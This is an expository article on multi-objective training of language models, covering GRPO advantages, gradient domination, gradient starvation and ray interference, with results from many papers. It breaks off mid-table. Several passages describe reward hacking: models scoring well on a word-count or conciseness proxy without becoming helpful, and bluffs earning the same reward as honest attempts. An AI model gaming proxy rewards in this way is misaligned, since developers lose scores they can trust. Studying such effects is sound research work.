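# How easy objectives crowd out hard ones when a model is trained on several at once

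## Training one model on several objectives

Developers usually want a large language model to do several things well, such as answer correctly, keep its answers short, refuse dangerous requests and tell the truth. They therefore train it on several objectives at once, each a numerical measure of one thing they want the model to do well. Often some objectives improve quickly while others stall or end up worse than they began. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, describe a common pattern in which training keeps improving the objectives that are easiest to optimize while the rest decline.

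### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters until the network predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet might.

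Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. It changes the model's parameters, normally without changing the network's design, so that some continuations become more probable and others less. Because every objective acts on the same parameters, a change that helps one can alter the model's behaviour on all the others.

Training needs a number that distinguishes better performance from worse, either a loss to lower or a reward to raise. When the model learns from example answers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each token of the example. This is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. A grader assigns a reward to a response that the model itself has written. For a maths problem, the reward might be 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise.

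The gradient turns such a number into a change of parameters. It records, for each parameter, how much the objective would improve if that parameter moved slightly. Taken together, these entries give the direction in which the objective improves fastest and how steep the improvement is. One training step moves the parameters $\theta$ a short way along the gradient $g$, with the learning rate $\alpha$ setting the length of the step:

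$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, g$$

Rewards bring a complication because a right-or-wrong verdict has no usable gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Policy-gradient methods get around this by sampling responses from the model and making the good ones more probable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), expresses the updates for both learning from examples and learning from rewards as a coefficient multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of the text. The coefficient is always 1 for example answers, while in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward. A negative coefficient makes a response less likely.

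### How several objectives become one number

The parameters can move in only one direction at a time, so the objectives have to be combined somewhere. The usual device is a weighted sum, also called scalarization. If objective $k$ gives a response the reward $r_k$ and has weight $w_k$, the response's total score is

$$s = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Several rewards can be combined into one by taking a weighted sum. Losses can be combined the same way, and the gradient of the weighted sum is the weighted sum of their gradients. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this step as unavoidable when a single reward has to represent correctness, format, safety and user preference together. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weights, according to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Kimi k1.5,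 another Chinese model, was trained on a combination of checkable rewards, a learned reward model and a length reward with its own explicit weight.

Adding the rewards for several objectives into one score loses information about how the model did on each. If accuracy and format are each worth 1 point, a correct answer in the wrong format scores the same as a wrong answer in the right format, and the training step treats them alike. Doubling the weight on accuracy breaks the tie, but someone has to decide that accuracy matters twice as much as format. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) holds that there is no natural way to add helpfulness and harmlessness. The weights also don't settle how much each objective influences the update, because equally weighted objectives can contribute very unequal shares of the gradient.

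### One step of GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, is a widely used method for turning rewards into model updates. Much of the recent evidence on competing objectives comes from GRPO or its close relatives. GRPO judges each response against other responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need a second network trained to predict how good a typical response would be.

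Suppose a model samples four responses to a maths problem, and the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If only response A is correct, the group's mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each reward leaves 0.75 for A and −0.25 for each of the others. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation of the four rewards, a measure of their spread that is about 0.43 here, gives each response's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the others in its group.

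| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| B | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update then makes every token of A more probable, with coefficient 1.73, and every token of B, C and D less probable, with coefficient −0.58. A clipping rule stops the push on a token once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. Many implementations also penalize the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy. Then the model samples new responses and the cycle repeats.

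*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on a convention. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, as statisticians do for a sample, changes the advantages to 1.5 and −0.5. Lambert discusses how dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages in lopsided groups. If two of the four responses had been correct, each correct one would have received an advantage of 1 instead of 1.73. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation for this reason.

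When all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *MGE-PO* (2026) states this for right-or-wrong rewards, and it holds whether the responses are all right or all wrong. The prompt then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes the standard procedure for several objectives, which is to combine a response's scores into a weighted sum and then put that sum through the same arithmetic as a single score. The resulting advantage applies to the whole response. If response A was correct but rude, and the score didn't penalize rudeness enough, the update makes the rude wording more likely along with the correct reasoning.

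### What "easy" and "hard" can mean

An objective may be easy because the model learns it quickly, and format is the standard example. *SAW* (2026) trained a small model to use software tools and found that its weighting method made the format reward plateau sooner, in the early-to-middle part of training, while correctness kept improving. At the plateau, the objective is saturated, which means that nearly every response meets it and its reward barely differs between responses.

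Other objectives are easy because ordinary responses often meet them by chance. Lu and Jiang gave a conciseness reward to any response shorter than the running average of earlier training responses. Lengths vary anyway, so some responses will usually fall below the average, and the optimizer can reinforce those from the start. Their harmlessness reward was an extreme case, at 0.999 out of 1 before training, because the classifier behind it detected toxic language, not compliance with dangerous requests.

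A model can also score well on an easy objective by taking a shortcut. When Lu and Jiang trained a model on conciseness alone, it ended with a perfect conciseness score, responses about two tokens long, and no correct answers. Their helpfulness reward on instruction-following prompts was a word count that topped out at 150 words, so any 150 words would earn the full reward. They chose it knowingly, citing earlier evidence that longer responses account for most of the reward gains in training for helpfulness. But a higher score on such a reward is weak evidence that the answers became more helpful.

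"Hard" is also ambiguous. Some objectives are hard only because they take a long time to learn, and these need long training with a steady signal. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the same work, that R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

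Rare success is a separate issue because most groups then provide no training signal. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of four contains a correct response only about 4% of the time, and the other 96% of groups give zero advantage. The share of zero-advantage groups varies by task. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) points out that filtering out these groups does not fix the imbalance, because the remaining batch then over-represents the tasks that had fewer of them.

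Finally, an objective can be hard because nobody has a good measure of it. Lambert calls the reward in training from human feedback "at best a proxy objective", and optimization exploits the gap between a proxy and the intended objective. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the behaviour it was supposed to track. The same objective can be both easy and hard, since harmlessness is trivially easy to satisfy when measured by a toxicity score but hard to achieve in the intended sense.

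### The comparison with training alone

When a model's score on one objective falls during joint training, the cause cannot be identified from the curve alone. The basic test is to train a separate copy of the same starting model on each objective, train another copy on all of them together, and compare the results. An objective has been crowded out if the other objectives caused its final score to be lower in the joint run than when it was trained alone.

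Lu and Jiang compared joint training with training on each objective alone, using a small open model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) on maths problems. They rewarded accuracy, conciseness and clarity, where clarity meant a marked final answer plus visible steps, such as numbered items or words like "first" and "then". Joint training raised clarity from 0.948 out of 1 to 0.992, but lowered conciseness from 1.000 to 0.969 and accuracy from 0.535 to 0.359. Training on accuracy alone was enough to bring clarity to 0.893.

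A fair comparison between a jointly trained model and a single-objective model requires that both receive the same amount of computation on the objective being tested. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's Whisper system, compared models trained only on English speech recognition with models trained on many languages and tasks. English recognition took up only 65% of the computation in the joint runs, so the comparison adjusted for that share. Small joint models still did worse than English-only ones, but the largest did better, so results from a small model may not hold for a large one.

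It also helps to compare whole training curves. If an objective reaches the level it would reach when trained alone, but later, joint training has only delayed it. Stopping the run too soon will make that delay look like a permanent loss. Early differences can still matter. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found that where joint training changed how well a task generalized to new data, the difference appeared early in training.

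Even a lasting gap may result from a real trade-off. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse. A model on the front faces a real trade-off, while a model below it could still improve on one objective without getting worse on any other. Three of Lu and Jiang's runs on instruction-following prompts show the difference. One used equal weights, and the others used MGDA and PAMA, two methods that compute the balance between objectives during training.

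| Method | Helpfulness (word count) | Following instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 |

PAMA's result cannot lie on the front, because MGDA beat it on all three objectives. Equal weights and MGDA each beat the other on at least one objective, so the comparison between them rules out neither. MGDA scored high on both word count and conciseness, even though they look like opposites. This was possible because a response counted as concise if it was shorter than the run's own past average, however long that average was. Whether two objectives conflict can therefore depend on how they are scored.

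Nobody knows the true Pareto front for a language model. Researchers can only approximate it by training many models with different weightings of the objectives, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that the direct method requires a full training run for each weighting. If they find a model that does better on the losing objective and no worse on the rest, the loss was avoidable, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it was unavoidable.

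The remaining possible explanation is that reinforcement learning is unstable, so a score can fall from its peak even when the model is trained on only one objective. Accuracy fell somewhat in this way in Lu and Jiang's accuracy-only runs. They therefore counted a decline as interference only if it exceeded both the noise between evaluations and 15% of the objective's observed range, and if some other objective improved after the peak. The measurements are also noisy. Lambert reports that the team behind the open model Olmo 3 evaluated the same models repeatedly and found a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 0.25 on a mathematics test. A one-point loss on GPQA in a single run is therefore very weak evidence of a real decline.

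Scores also change for reasons unrelated to competing rewards. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.0% on a mathematics competition, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attributed the lower score to the small set of conversational examples they had used to start training the early version.

These comparisons can't detect an objective that the reward never measured. If no grader scores honesty, the model may become more or less honest, but it would be wrong to say that other objectives crowded honesty out, because the reward never included it.

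Honesty and harmlessness seem likely to lose out to other objectives because they are hard to grade. A program can easily count tokens or check a sum, but judging whether an answer is sincere or a request is dangerous takes a grader that can itself be wrong. Such properties may lose systematically whenever they share a model with easier objectives, in which case they should end below the levels they reach when trained alone, across different models, graders and weights. Alternatively, the loser may depend on how developers measure and reward each objective, in which case a new grader or weighting should change which objective loses. Lu and Jiang's maths runs give some early support to the second view, since accuracy lost there despite having an exact answer key.

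## How gradient size decides which objective leads the update

An objective can lose influence in joint training just because its gradient is small. Each step adds the objectives' gradients together, and a large gradient affects the sum more than a small one, however much the developer values each objective. Gradient domination occurs when one gradient is large enough to determine most of the combined update.

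### Averaging gradients of length 10 and 1

Suppose objective A has a gradient of length 10 and objective B has one of length 1. Let them point at right angles, so that a small step along one neither helps nor harms the other. With A's gradient along the horizontal axis and B's along the vertical, the average is

$$\bar g = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(10, 0) + (0, 1)\big] = (5,\ 0.5)$$

This average points less than 6 degrees away from A's gradient. For a small step, each objective improves by roughly the learning rate times the inner product of its own gradient with the update. That inner product is 10 × 5 = 50 for A and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for B. A improves 100 times as fast as B, though its gradient is only 10 times as long, because a longer gradient both gives A a larger share of the update and makes A improve more steeply along it.

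So far, A's larger gradient has not harmed B. Trained alone at the same learning rate, B would improve by 1 per step, and it improves by only 0.5 here because the update averages two objectives. A's larger gradient slows B when the step has to be limited. A learning rate that suits B may make A overshoot, in which case the developer has to lower it for both. Many training runs also clip the gradient, which means shrinking it whenever its length exceeds a maximum. With a maximum of 1, the average shrinks to about (1, 0.1), and B moves a tenth as far as it would alone. A's larger gradient can also make B worse when the two objectives conflict only mildly. If the angle between their gradients were 96 degrees instead of 90, each small step would leave B slightly worse off.

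*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in terms of learning rates. When all tasks share one fixed rate, a task whose gradient is 5.7 times as large as the other tasks' gradients trains as if its rate were 5.7 times higher. Lowering the shared rate to keep that task stable leaves the others undertrained.

In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect by training a small forecasting network with plain gradient descent on three sets of sine waves of different scales. The loss multiplied the sets' gradients by about 1, 10 and 100. The largest-scale waves converged 50 times faster than the smallest. Computing the loss on rescaled data removed the multipliers, and all three sets then converged at a similar pace. Matching only the length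 of the total gradient did not eliminate the difference in convergence speed.

### What Adam changes

Developers usually train language models with Adam, or a variant of it, instead of plain gradient descent. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $\hat m$, and a running average of its square, $\hat v$. It then moves the parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

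where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take a single parameter to which A contributes 10 and B contributes 1 at every step. The average is 5.5 and the square root of the average square is also 5.5, so the parameter moves by $\alpha$. Multiplying both contributions by a thousand would change nothing. But A still supplies ten elevenths of the move, because Adam divides a sum that already contains both objectives in fixed proportions.

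With many parameters, the objectives' shares of the update can shift, because Adam has a separate divisor for each parameter and scales B's gradient up wherever A's is absent. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that in networks with a shared body and a separate output layer for each task, a task's loss scale cancels out in its own output layer but not in the shared body. Language models normally share all their parameters between objectives, though two objectives may still depend on different parameters to different degrees. *Task-Contribution Dynamics of Adam in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) analysed a small physics problem and found that Adam's shared average of squared gradients redistributes the tasks' contributions from step to step, partly according to how each task's gradient is spread over the parameters. The difference between two objectives'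 raw gradient lengths is therefore only a rough guide to the difference between their contributions to the update.

Giving each task its own running averages removes the imbalance before the tasks are combined. *AdaTask* (2022) separates both of the optimizer's averages because a dominant task can take over either one. This uses more memory, since four tasks need eight running averages per parameter instead of two. *Discovery of Visual Semantics by Unsupervised and Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2017) reports that normalizing each task separately could help or damage what the network learned.

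### Measuring the imbalance in language models

Wu and colleagues looked for gradient domination in reinforcement learning on several tasks at once. They used GRPO to train instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2, with 3 billion. One mix covered four domains:

- Code, made up of programming-contest problems
- Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target
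- MATH, a set of challenging mathematics problems
- FinQA, which asks questions about financial tables and text

The other mix contained three maths tasks: basic Arithmetic, MATH and the harder DeepScaleR. Every task was equally likely to be selected, so a large dataset could not dominate through size alone. A response scored 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

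The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate, so its squared length overestimates the true squared length on average. Wu and colleagues split each batch in half, computed a gradient on each half and took the inner product of the two, so that the independent noise cancelled on average. To save computation, they did this only for the model's last attention block. They also checked the first and middle blocks of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the same tasks dominated.

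In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Code's squared gradient length was up to 15 times that of MATH. In the maths mix, Arithmetic's squared length was up to 33 times that of the other tasks. The gradients themselves were therefore up to about 3.9 and 5.7 times as long. Gradient sizes were also imbalanced in the smaller models.

### Whether large gradients meant large gains

A long gradient would be welcome if it marked the task with the most left to learn. Wu and colleagues tested this by defining a task's learning gain at step $t$ as its average training reward over the next $s$ steps minus its average over the previous $s$ steps:

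$$G_t = \frac{(R_{t+1} + \dots + R_{t+s}) - (R_{t-1} + \dots + R_{t-s})}{s}$$

where $R_k$ is the training reward at step $k$.

They set $s$ to 75 for the four domains and 25 for the maths tasks, and measured the gain at three evenly spaced points. Code had the largest gradient throughout training but one of the lowest gains. After the halfway point, arithmetic had the lowest gain of the maths tasks but still had the largest gradient.

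They explain that the link between gradient length and room for improvement depends on the shape of each task's loss. If the losses $50x^2$ and $0.5x^2$ are each 0.5 above their minimum, the first has a gradient of length 10 and the second has a gradient of length 1, though both have the same amount left to gain. A shrinking gradient does indicate shrinking gains within one task, because the shape is roughly stable, but comparing gradient lengths between tasks doesn't show which has more to gain.

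Most of the small-gradient tasks also gained more than the dominant one in these results, which makes it less clear that the dominant task kept them from learning. They might still have gained more in a balanced run. A task's gain also includes any effect of training on the other tasks, so it does not isolate the effect of the task's own gradient.

Wu and colleagues then tried sampling tasks according to gradient length, with each task sampled at least 10% of the time. If the tasks with long gradients were the most productive to train on, this should have raised average test accuracy.

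| Model | Four domains, equal sampling | Four domains, by gradient | Maths tasks, equal sampling | Maths tasks, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 52.37 | 50.46 | 63.33 | 64.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.62 | 46.12 | 55.60 | 55.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.97 | 60.48 | 69.67 | 66.00 |

The average fell in five of the six comparisons. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Code rose from 49.16 to 50.70 while Countdown fell from 59.00 to 53.00. In the maths mix, Arithmetic, which had almost no room to improve, rose from 99.20 to 99.60, while DeepScaleR fell from 41.40 to 34.20.

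Most of the differences in the averages are too small to mean much. Wu and colleagues also ran a version so mild that its sampling was nearly identical to equal sampling, yet Llama's four-domain average was 43.69 instead of 46.62. If two almost identical procedures can differ by about 3 points, a drop of 1.5 is weak evidence of harm. The results do support Wu and colleagues' narrower conclusion that gradient length is an unreliable guide to where training will improve performance.

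### What the imbalance does not come from

GRPO multiplies each response's gradient by its advantage, and within a task, larger absolute advantages went with longer gradients. But the same advantage corresponded to very different gradient lengths across tasks, with MATH producing much shorter gradients than FinQA. The variation in rewards within a group, which determines the advantages, therefore cannot fully explain the differences in gradient length.

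Accuracy also did not explain why some tasks had larger gradients than others. Gradients shrank as accuracy rose within a task, but there was no consistent pattern between tasks. Prompt length did not explain the differences either. FinQA had the longest prompts, averaging 1,162 tokens, and large gradients, but Arithmetic had the largest gradients in its mix with the shortest prompts, at 105 tokens. Response length had no clear relationship to gradient size.

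Wu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to inherent differences between tasks but say they cannot yet explain it. Responses to similar problems may push the parameters in similar directions, so their gradients add up, while gradients from varied problems partly cancel. That might fit Arithmetic, but it is harder to see why it would fit Code. Several factors may also be acting together, and six distinct tasks are too few to rule that out.

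The task that dominates the gradient can be easy or hard. Arithmetic, which dominated one mix, was the easiest task in it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the dominant task was Code, which had the lowest final accuracy of the four domains. A developer therefore has to measure the gradients to find out which objective leads the update.

The study also does not show crowding out. It compared ways of sampling a mixture, but it did not compare joint training with separate training or test whether equalizing the gradients improved the small-gradient tasks.

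### Attempts to correct it

Some later methods even out the advantages between tasks. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of long-document task. They divided advantages by a typical reward spread for each task and also reweighted prompts by difficulty. The average benchmark score rose from 62.2 to 63.0, but they didn't test the normalization separately, and two other settings of the difficulty adjustment scored below ordinary GRPO. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar normalization as a baseline on a Qwen model trained on maths and chat. The baseline scored 41.9 overall, against 40.4 for simple mixing, but did not improve maths. Both results are weak tests of gradient domination, because equal advantages do not guarantee equal gradients.

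A more direct correction had little effect in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao and Rachuri, 2026). Rao and Rachuri trained Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and generates images, on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The image-generation gradient was 11 to 14 times as large as the question-answering gradient, and the two were almost at right angles. The difference in size came mainly from output length, because the training loss summed over tokens and each image took 576 tokens, compared with roughly 30 to 100 for a text answer.

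Training the 7-billion-parameter version on question answering alone raised its score by 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 6. Adding image generation with equal weight erased the gain. Rao and Rachuri then equalized the gradients, using two methods with fixed weights and one modelled on GradNorm, an earlier loss-balancing technique. The improvements were only 0.01 to 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Image generation had not improved even when trained alone, and its loss stayed near the level of random guessing. Balancing may have helped so little because much of each update still came from a gradient with no useful signal.

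*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that correction can help. The researchers trained separate specialists in maths, coding and instruction following, then had all three teach one student model by scoring each token it wrote. Instruction following accounted for about 1% of the response tokens but 94% of the combined gradient in the initial 4-billion-parameter student. That student's maths score fell from 52.2 before training to 50.2 after it learned from all three specialists. It could have improved at maths, since a student taught only by the maths specialist reached 53.9.

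Rescaling each specialist's feedback by its spread brought the joint student to 54.0 without lowering its instruction-following score. A simpler test changed only one weight at a time. Cutting the weight on instruction following to a quarter raised maths by 2.8 points in the 4-billion model and 3.1 in the 2-billion model. Doubling the weight on maths raised it by only 1.7 and 1.0 points, and the smaller gain was within the noise. This difference is expected with gradients of lengths 10 and 1, because doubling the shorter one leaves a ratio of 5 to 1, while quartering the longer one leaves 2.5 to 1.

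In this case, one objective's larger gradients crowded out another objective, and rescaling recovered most of the lost performance. But the student models learned from specialbits of token-by-token feedback given by specialist models, not from task rewards through GRPO. Instruction following still had 64% of the initial gradient after rescaling, so the objectives did not need equal shares for rescaling to help. Li and colleagues found no clear gain in an earlier comparison that used a Qwen3 model of similar size and a different setup.

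## How a fast-learned objective can delay or block a slow one

A model learns some objectives faster than others, and a slow one can look crowded out when it is only late. Suppose that two skills develop independently and that each skill's success rate $x$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,x(1-x)$$

Progress is slow near 0 and near 1, and fastest in between. Both skills start at 1%, with $k = 1$ for the fast skill and $k = 0.1$ for the slow one.

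| Time | Fast skill | Slow skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 9 | 99% | 2% |
| 20 | 100% | 7% |
| 46 | 100% | 50% |
| 92 | 100% | 99% |

If a developer stops training at time 20, the model has mastered the fast skill but manages the slow one only 7% of the time. The slow skill would also be at 7% if the model had never trained on the fast one, because neither skill appears in the other's equation, so the shortfall comes entirely from when training stopped. Suppression occurs when the fast skill makes the slow skill's curve rise later than it would alone, or fall. This effect can be temporary or lasting.

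Real networks often show similar S-shaped curves. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) derives them for a simple classifier under strong assumptions. It also shows that the classifier reaches a given confidence sooner on classes that appear more often.

Unrelated skills can affect each other through the optimizer. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a small network on two independent puzzles, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network began to make rapid progress on the rare puzzle only after it had finished learning the common one. The rare puzzle took about twice as long to learn as the common one, rather than ten times as long.

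They explained this with a simplified model. Under plain gradient descent, the rare skill's learning time grew roughly in proportion to its rarity. Under an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, it levelled off at twice the common skill's time, however rare the skill was. This happens because the common skill's larger gradient determines nearly every sign until it has almost vanished, after which the rare skill is learned at full speed. Adam fell between the two. In this model, the common skill delays the rare one, but only for a limited time.

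### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which the delay is effectively permanent. It arises when two features of the data can both reduce the same loss. If a classifier gives the correct class probability $p$, the cross-entropy loss on that example is $-\log p$, and the gradient for every parameter contains the factor $1-p$. Once one feature has raised $p$ to 0.99, that factor is 0.01. This also shrinks the gradient for learning the second feature, even if the network has learned nothing about it.

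Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, illustrated this with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement no straight line could separate the classes, and a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes. The horizontal coordinate alone was then enough to drive the loss close to zero, and the network ignored the vertical one. Its boundary ran very close to the points, so small changes to the input could flip its prediction. Longer training, Adam and several standard regularization methods did not restore the curved boundary.

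Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a bound that can be used to work out how long the neglected feature would take to learn. They considered one feature that appears in every example of a class and another that appears in only a fraction $\lambda$ of them. Either feature, when present, identifies the class perfectly. Under their assumptions, the network's confidence from the rare feature alone, expressed as log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is at most $\lambda$ times its confidence from the common feature alone.

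With $\lambda = 0.1$, a network that is 99.99% confident from the common feature is at most 72% confident from the rare one. For it to reach 99% from the rare feature, its probability of error from the common one would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$. Log-odds grow no faster than the logarithm of training time in this model, so no real run would get that far, and what is mathematically a delay blocks the rare feature in practice.

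Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. It scored 100% on new photographs altered the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The network had relied on brightness, although the training photographs still contained every other difference between cats and dogs.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved more generally that, in a simplified network with two coupled features, strengthening the dominant feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs so that the network learns the features independently. It restored the curved boundary in the crescent example.

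The argument doesn't carry over directly to objectives with separate losses. If objective A has the loss $-\log p_A$ and objective B has the loss $-\log p_B$, mastering A shrinks only A's gradient. B's gradient keeps its own factor, $1-p_B$, so saturating A would leave the slower B with a larger share of the update instead of depriving it of gradient.

An easy behavior can still starve a hard one within a single objective, when either can satisfy the reward. Under Lu and Jiang's word-count reward, once a model had learned to write 150 words, it got no further incentive to become more helpful. A similar problem can arise when a confident bluff and an honest attempt at a hard question can earn the same reward.

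Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, looked for a related effect in language models. The fast skill was predicting routine code symbols such as "=" and ";", and the slow one was tracing a variable back to its definition. The two skills compete for attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when the model processes the current one. Attention weights sum to 1, and the gradient that would raise a token's weight is proportional to the weight it already has. If nearly all the weight is on the routine symbols, the variable's definition gets almost no gradient.

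Zhao and Du tested this by intervening in the training of a small transformer. When they blocked the gradients from the routine symbols or removed those symbols from the data, the model learned to trace variables sooner. Adding noise to the variables' gradients slowed learning. The unmodified model still learned to trace variables, so the routine symbols had delayed the skill but not blocked it.

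The evidence from Pythia, a family of openly released language models, is weaker. In the 160-million-parameter version, the gradient was barely aligned with the slow skill at first, and the alignment rose steadily only from step 20,000. A skill that was slow to learn but independent of the fast one could produce the same curve.

### Ray interference

Reinforcement learning creates another route to suppression, and this one doesn't need a shared loss. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, identified two conditions that are fairly harmless apart but cause long plateaus together:

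- Interference: the components of the objective have conflicting gradients, so improving one makes another worse.
- Coupling: how fast a component improves depends on how well the model already performs on it.

Their smallest example has two situations, each with its own correct action out of two. The model's success rates are $J_1$ and $J_2$. The situations share one parameter, a general preference for one action over the other, and they pull it in opposite directions. Writing $a = J_1(1-J_1)$ and $b = J_2(1-J_2)$, the success rates change as

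$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2a^2 - ab \qquad\qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = 2b^2 - ab$$

The squared term is a component's gain from its own gradient, and $-ab$ is its loss from the other component's gradient. $J_2$ therefore falls whenever $a$ is more than twice $b$. Schaul and colleagues call such a region winner-take-all because following the combined gradient improves one component while the rest stall or decline.

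If a model starts with $J_1$ at 30% and $J_2$ at 5%, then $a$ is 0.21 and $b$ is about 0.05. In a numerical solution of the equations, $J_2$ falls to about 1% while $J_1$ climbs to 98%. By then $a$ is finally small enough for $J_2$ to recover, but $J_2$'s own gradient is tiny too. $J_2$ reaches 50% after about 110 time units, compared with about 12 if it were trained alone from the same 5%.

Supervised learning on the same problem has the same interference but no plateau. Showing the model the correct action gives each component's gradient the factor $1-J$ instead of $J(1-J)$. For a skill at 1%, that is 0.99 instead of 0.0099. The equation for the lagging component becomes

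$$\frac{dJ_2}{dt} = J_2(1-J_2)\,\big[\,2(1-J_2) - (1-J_1)\,\big]$$

From the same starting point the bracket is 1.2, so $J_2$ rises from the first step. A component that lags contributes a larger gradient to the shared parameters under supervised learning, whereas under reinforcement learning a component with a very low success rate contributes almost no gradient.

In on-policy reinforcement learning, which includes GRPO in its usual form, the model trains on responses it has just written. If it rarely succeeds at something, its data contain few successes to reinforce. A supervised dataset, by contrast, contains the correct answer however badly the model is doing. Objectives can interfere with each other in both kinds of training because they share parameters, but normally only on-policy reinforcement learning also makes the training data depend on the model's current performance.

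Schaul and colleagues found that plateaus were more likely when the starting success rates were unequal. With eight components that interfered with each other, the model tended to learn the later ones one at a time, and each plateau was far longer than the one before. The plateaus disappeared when they either gave each component its own parameters or collected data from random actions instead of the model's own choices.

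### Coupling in language model training

Language models have the same coupling. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with maximum likelihood, the principle behind most supervised training. For a prompt the model solves with probability $p$, reinforcement learning follows the gradient of $p$, while maximum likelihood follows the gradient of $\log p$, which is $1/p$ times as large. A prompt the model solves once in a hundred attempts would therefore get 100 times as much weight under maximum likelihood.

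Their method, MaxRL, restores part of that weight by dividing each GRPO-style advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) derives the weight each rule gives a prompt as a function of the prompt's solve rate. For right-or-wrong rewards, the formulas give the following values.

| Rule | Solved 50% of the time | Solved 10% | Solved 1% |
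|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| GRPO | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| MaxRL | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Ordinary GRPO thus weakens the coupling but doesn't remove it. MaxRL gives harder prompts more weight than easier ones, and Tajwar and colleagues report that it outperformed GRPO on every model and task they tried. A better weighting could help even without interference, so that result doesn't show that easy problems had been suppressing hard ones. Decugis and colleagues found that weighting hard prompts more heavily makes the updates noisier. No weighting helps when every response in a group fails.

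### Do easy problems suppress hard ones?

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested directly for ray interference. They collected 256 maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, then trained the model on these alone or together with easier problems, which it initially solved about 30% of the time. The first two columns of results below are for the hard training problems, and the last is for AIME 2025, a separate maths competition.

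| Training set | Hard, one attempt | Hard, within 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% |
| Hard only | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% |
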